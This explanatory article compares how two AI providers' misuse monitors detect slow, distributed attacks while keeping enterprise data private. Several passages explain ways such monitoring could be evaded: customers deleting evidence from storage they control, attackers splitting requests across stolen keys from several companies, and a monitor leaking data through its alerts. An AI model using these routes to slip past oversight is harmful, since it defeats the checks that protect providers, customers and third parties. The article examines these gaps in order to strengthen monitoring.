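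Human review was a separate obstacle. Rules restrict who may see privileged legal papers, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports. A tamper-proof log can prove that only three people at Anthropic opened a document, but that does not help a law firm if none of the three had the right to read it. The firms wanted their own trained and cleared staff to do the review.

Anthropic published this summary of the complaints alongside a product designed to address them, so the summary probably leaves out objections that the product doesn't resolve. Although OpenAI was a competitor making a sales pitch, its account in August agreed with Anthropic's on the main point, that retention requirements clashed with many organisations' security obligations.

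### Two replacements within two weeks

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across related requests while keeping the company's promise of zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported an example in which several requests each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

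Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. The timing looks like a reply to OpenAI, but the project had probably started earlier, because 13 days is a short time to consult more than 100 customers. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 with ZDR. For some months, Anthropic therefore gave up the stored records it had called necessary in June. It may have judged that large, vetted companies were unlikely attackers, or that losing them would cost too much revenue.

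According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), EFS entered public beta on 23 November. Eligible organisations can use it through Anthropic's platform, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's service to follow. OpenAI had planned to start rolling out PSP in September, and its documentation in November listed PSP as an option for ZDR customers, with a setup guide and a technical white paper. Neither system applies to ordinary consumer accounts.

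### One request under each design

Suppose someone using a bank's account asks an AI agent which service accounts can read the payments database, as an administrator might during an audit. Two hours later, in a new session, someone asks for a script that copies a large table to an outside server. That could be a backup, or an intruder with a stolen key could be taking the data.

Under the June rule, Anthropic or the bank's cloud provider stores both exchanges. Anthropic's software analyzes them together and flags them, and an approved reviewer at Anthropic can then read the text. The bank may not know this has happened until Anthropic contacts it.

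With PSP, the exchanges go into storage that the bank controls, where OpenAI's software analyses them. The bank receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity, perhaps "cyber, high". OpenAI uses this safety signal to decide whether to act against the account. The bank's staff look up the two requests in their own records. If they find that an administrator was moving a database, they can show OpenAI the relevant messages and ask it to reverse its decision.

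EFS also leaves the conversations in the bank's own cloud account. Its software analyses a rolling window of traffic and creates a Safety Case, which the bank can collect from its storage or send to the system that tracks its other security alerts. According to Pogorelec, the case doesn't include prompts or responses. The bank's security team therefore has to open the transcripts separately. Abdullahi explains that the team then reports back to Anthropic.

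The table compares the three designs. For EFS, it assumes that the customer has turned on all the privacy options, which Anthropic offers separately.

| | 30-day retention | PSP with ZDR | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Anthropic or its cloud partner | Storage the customer controls | The customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | The provider, or the customer if eligible | The customer | The customer |
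| What reads the content | Anthropic's safety software | OpenAI's safety software | Safety software run by Anthropic or the cloud provider |
| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets type and severity | The customer |
| Who can investigate | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| How to appeal | No procedure in the published policy | The customer chooses what to show OpenAI | No procedure in the announcement |

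In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia described the August dispute as being about how much raw content a provider needs beyond the signals it keeps. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI was willing to keep the alert and leave the investigation to the customer. Within a week of the article's publication, Anthropic had adopted most of OpenAI's position.

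### A new copy of everything

Gogia also pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some data. Under the original ZDR, the provider kept no copy of a conversation, and the customer could choose not to keep one either. Under the new designs, someone has to store it. The Stack, a technology news site, notes that EFS still requires customers to keep data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. A law firm that used to keep no record of its prompts now has an archive of them, which an intruder could steal.

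The firm holds the keys to that archive, but the provider's software must be able to use them because it has to decrypt the text to analyse it. Anthropic already offers customer-managed keys for other data. According to Anthropic, the customer creates a key in its own cloud account, Anthropic uses the key to encrypt and decrypt the data, and the cloud provider's audit log records each use. Such a log could show that software had opened the archive when no analysis was due, but not what the software did with the decrypted text.

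Customers also have to do work that the provider's reviewers used to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns regulated firms that they must now staff the alert queue themselves. Suppose a bank runs a million agent sessions a month and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, or 1,000 sessions. If each takes 20 minutes to check, the bank would spend about 333 hours a month, the work of two full-time analysts, on false alarms alone. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the bank would pay its cloud provider to store the data and for each time software reads it.

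Many large banks have such teams already. A small clinic probably doesn't, and it might be tempted to close alerts unread.

### Exceptions that permit retention

US law requires AI providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI therefore keeps images that its classifier flags as possible cases and has people review them, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). This means a reviewer could see a medical photograph that the classifier flagged by mistake.

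OpenAI has also reserved broader rights in its documentation. After notifying a customer in writing, it may make particular models ineligible for Zero Data Retention for that customer and move the customer to one of two other arrangements. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted content on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI staff may read content that a classifier has flagged. OpenAI reserves Safety Retention for cases where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

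Under these terms, the two companies differ less than they seemed to in August. Anthropic had imposed retention on every customer of certain models, while OpenAI kept the option of imposing it on chosen customers. OpenAI's approach affects fewer customers, but none can be sure it will never be affected.

In August, OpenAI described a version of PSP in which it would store the content but the customer would control the encryption keys. The November documentation for Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, mentions encryption but doesn't specify who has the keys. If only the customer has them, OpenAI's staff would need the customer's help to read the content, but if OpenAI has them, staff are kept out only by a policy that OpenAI could change.

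### When the customer is the attacker

Sending alerts to the customer works well if the attacker is an outsider with a stolen key or an employee acting alone. Anthropic lists stolen and leaked credentials among the main things EFS looks for. In these cases the customer has good reason to investigate, and it may know at once, for example, that nobody on its payments team works at three in the morning.

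Alerting the customer works badly if the people who run the company are the attackers, because they learn from the alert that their activity has been detected. They could then change their methods or claim that the activity was an authorised test. PSP offers some protection because OpenAI receives the category and severity directly and can suspend the account without waiting for an explanation. Under EFS, as Anthropic describes it, the flags go to customers. The description does not cover what Anthropic itself learns from a case, or what it does if the customer never responds.

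A dishonest customer could also tamper with the evidence. Whoever controls a storage account can usually delete files from it, and EFS customers keep the data under their own retention policies. A provider could guard against this by keeping a hash of every exchange. If the customer later removed or edited an exchange, its hash would no longer match anything in the customer's records. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so ten million exchanges a month would need 320 megabytes. The customer would have to mix a secret random value into each hash, because otherwise the provider could identify short prompts by hashing guesses. Neither company mentioned such a check when it announced its system.

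Vetting reduces the problem, because both companies offer these arrangements only to organisations they consider eligible. The Iranian developer who spread malware projects over 16 free accounts is very unlikely to have qualified. But some eligible customers resell access as part of their own products. Anthropic's announcement includes endorsements from companies that build programming agents and financial research tools for others. Such a company may be honest and still have an attacker among its users. It knows those users much better than Anthropic does, but the monitor is useful there only if the alert identifies the user responsible and the company is willing to lose that user's business.

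### An attack spread over several customers

An intruder with keys stolen from three companies could send four requests through each without opening an account. A monitor that needs at least six related requests to recognise the plan would never raise an alarm if it analysed each company's storage separately.

Both companies acknowledge the danger of coordination across accounts. Anthropic argued that effective detection requires correlating data "across time and accounts". But one large customer can have thousands of accounts, so this could mean comparing accounts only within that customer. Neither company said in its announcement whether its software compares data stored for different customers. For Claude on Amazon Bedrock and for deployments managed by Google, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and all the data stays within its environment. That would make it hard to compare an attack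 there with requests on Anthropic's own platform.

OpenAI could look for clusters in the safety signals it receives, but these contain too little information to reveal a small campaign. Suppose it has 1,000 customers and each has a 2% chance of producing a false cyber alert in any week. It should expect about 20 false alerts a week, and chance alone would often move that number up or down by four or five. An attacker who triggered alerts at five more companies would raise the total to about 25, which is within the normal weekly variation.

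More detailed signals, such as embeddings of the suspicious requests, would help. Matching embeddings from three companies could reveal that somebody was working on the same target through all three. But an embedding represents the meaning of a text, so sending one to the provider would disclose part of what the customers wanted to keep private. Adding noise, as in differential privacy, would protect the customers but would also hide an attack that involved only three of them.

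### What confidential computing can certify

A bank that stores its own data still has to trust the provider's monitor to read it and send back only an alert. Gogia considers PSP feasible because the security industry has long worked with derived signals, but sees verification as the hard part. Tetali, an engineer who builds privacy systems at OpenAI, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and related techniques can give stronger guarantees than policy alone.

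Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and as it travels over a network. To use the data, a program must first decrypt it in the computer's memory, where an administrator could normally read it. With confidential computing, the processor isolates and encrypts the program's memory, so even the machine's operator sees only scrambled data.

Remote attestation lets the customer check what is running inside, much as it can let an API's customers check which model weights a server has loaded. A monitoring system could use it as follows:

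1. The hardware sends a signed hash of the monitoring program to the customer's key service.
2. The key service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version the customer has approved.
3. If they match, the key service releases the decryption key to that program and to no other.
4. The program decrypts the conversations, analyses them and sends out an alert.

The signature certifies only that an approved program is running on genuine hardware, not that the program monitors well or keeps secrets. An approved program with a hidden flaw could leak information through the alerts themselves. Suppose that an alert can have one of ten categories and one of four levels of severity. There are then 40 possible alerts, so each one can carry at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits. Twenty alerts a month could reveal about 106 bits, roughly enough for a 13-letter word (their timing could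 add a little more). If the program could send an alert after each of a million requests, the total would be about 660 kilobytes, enough for a long novel. Limiting the number and format of alerts therefore gives a customer real protection, even against a program it doesn't fully understand.

Software updates are harder. Attackers change their methods, so a provider needs to change its monitor often, and each change produces a new hash. Customers who must approve every version face the same problem as users who must approve every new tool description, and will probably stop reading them. If they approve anything the provider signs, the hash protects them only from outsiders. The provider could publish every version in a public log for specialists to examine, but attackers could then study the monitor too.

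Tetali lists updates among the open problems, along with appeals, incidents, operational trade-offs and the choice of which components to trust. Appeals and incidents are hard to handle because the engineers who could fix a fault can't see the text that caused it. If the monitor wrongly flags a hospital, they depend on the hospital to send an example, which it may not be allowed to do.

If a customer distrusts the provider's staff, the trusted area must include the servers that run the AI model as well as the monitor, because the model also processes every prompt. The hardware protection can also be broken. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing systems. The attack requires physical access to a server, which the operator of a data centre has. The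 technology is still a large improvement for a bank worried about a curious employee at its AI provider, but it offers less protection against a government with access to the building.

OpenAI's August preview described encryption and customer-held keys but did not mention confidential computing, and neither did Anthropic's announcement of EFS. Tetali calls the subject an open area of exploration, so a reader should not assume that either product already offers these guarantees.

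### Data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to collect no more personal data than its purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary, but sets no fixed retention period. A provider that stores everything to detect slow attacks must be able to explain why a shorter period or a smaller record would not be enough. Detecting espionage is a better reason to keep full text for 30 days than detecting Best-of-N jailbreaking, which is a weak one.

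The regulation also distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles it on the controller's instructions. Business customers are usually the controllers, and AI providers are usually their processors. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) lists abuse, trust and safety monitoring among the services the company performs on a customer's behalf.

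That description fits a monitor that looks for stolen keys, because the customer wants to find them. It fits less well when the provider is looking for misuse by the customer or protecting strangers whom the customer might harm. Under the GDPR, a processor that decides for itself why to use data counts as a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. It might well have one, since preventing serious crime is a legitimate interest, but it would then owe duties directly to the people whose data it reads. A provider that sends alerts only to the customer can more easily argue that it is still a processor.

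Processors also need the controller's permission before bringing in another company to handle the data, which explains the paperwork that banks complained about. Customer-controlled storage avoids some of this paperwork, because the data stays with a cloud provider that the bank has already approved. But the bank then has more duties, such as considering the archive of AI conversations as well as its usual files when a client asks it to erase personal data.

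US health law does not forbid retention as such. OpenAI lets customers with a suitable agreement process protected health information on eligible parts of its API, even where OpenAI stores the content. Gartner's Apeksha Kaushik told CBINEWS that designs like PSP might make it easier for finance and healthcare companies to adopt AI, depending on the details and on regulators' guidance. She advised consulting a lawyer.

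### Court orders

A court can override a deletion policy. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those of chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), whose conversations it did not store. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September.

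Customers under the 30-day rule would have had less protection from an order like this. Anthropic keeps data past its deletion schedule when the law requires it, so a lawsuit between Anthropic and a third party could extend how long it stores an unrelated hospital's prompts. With EFS or the ZDR version of PSP, the provider has no copy of its own, so a court would normally have to get the conversations from the hospital.

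That is worse for some customers, because a US company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, which can mean suspending automatic deletion. If it stores a month of conversations for its AI provider's monitor, those conversations are records too. Its opponents may demand them, and a rolling 30-day store can grow into an archive covering years of litigation. Under the original ZDR, a company that kept no logs of its own would have had no conversations to hand over.

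The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that a US provider controls, even on servers abroad, so the storage location does not settle which government can get the data. A provider that stores only encrypted text and can't use the key has little to give them. But these monitors need to use the key regularly, and courts have not yet decided whether regular use amounts to control.

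### No published detection rates

OpenAI's preview, Anthropic's announcement and Pogorelec's account of the November beta give no recall or false positive rates. Customers are therefore storing large amounts of confidential text for monitors whose benefit they can't estimate. Published tests of other stateful monitors are a poor substitute. At its stricter setting, Brown and colleagues' monitor missed about a third of the distributed attacks in their larger test, but nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows whether those companies' systems do better.

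The new designs also make some of these figures harder to measure. Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers could read a flagged conversation and decide whether the alarm was genuine. With EFS, Anthropic depends on what customers report. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 cases and customers answer 300 of them, calling 60 genuine. That is 20% of the answered cases, but the share of all cases that are genuine could be from 6% to 76%, depending on the 700 that nobody answered. Customers may also be reluctant to admit that an employee attacked another company.

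Planted attacks would give a better measure of recall. A customer could hire a team to split a harmless imitation of a break-in over many sessions, without telling the monitor's operators the date, and count how many attempts produced a Safety Case. The customer could then publish the result without releasing any real conversations. Banks already pay for tests like this on their other defences, and several could pool their results to compare the two providers.
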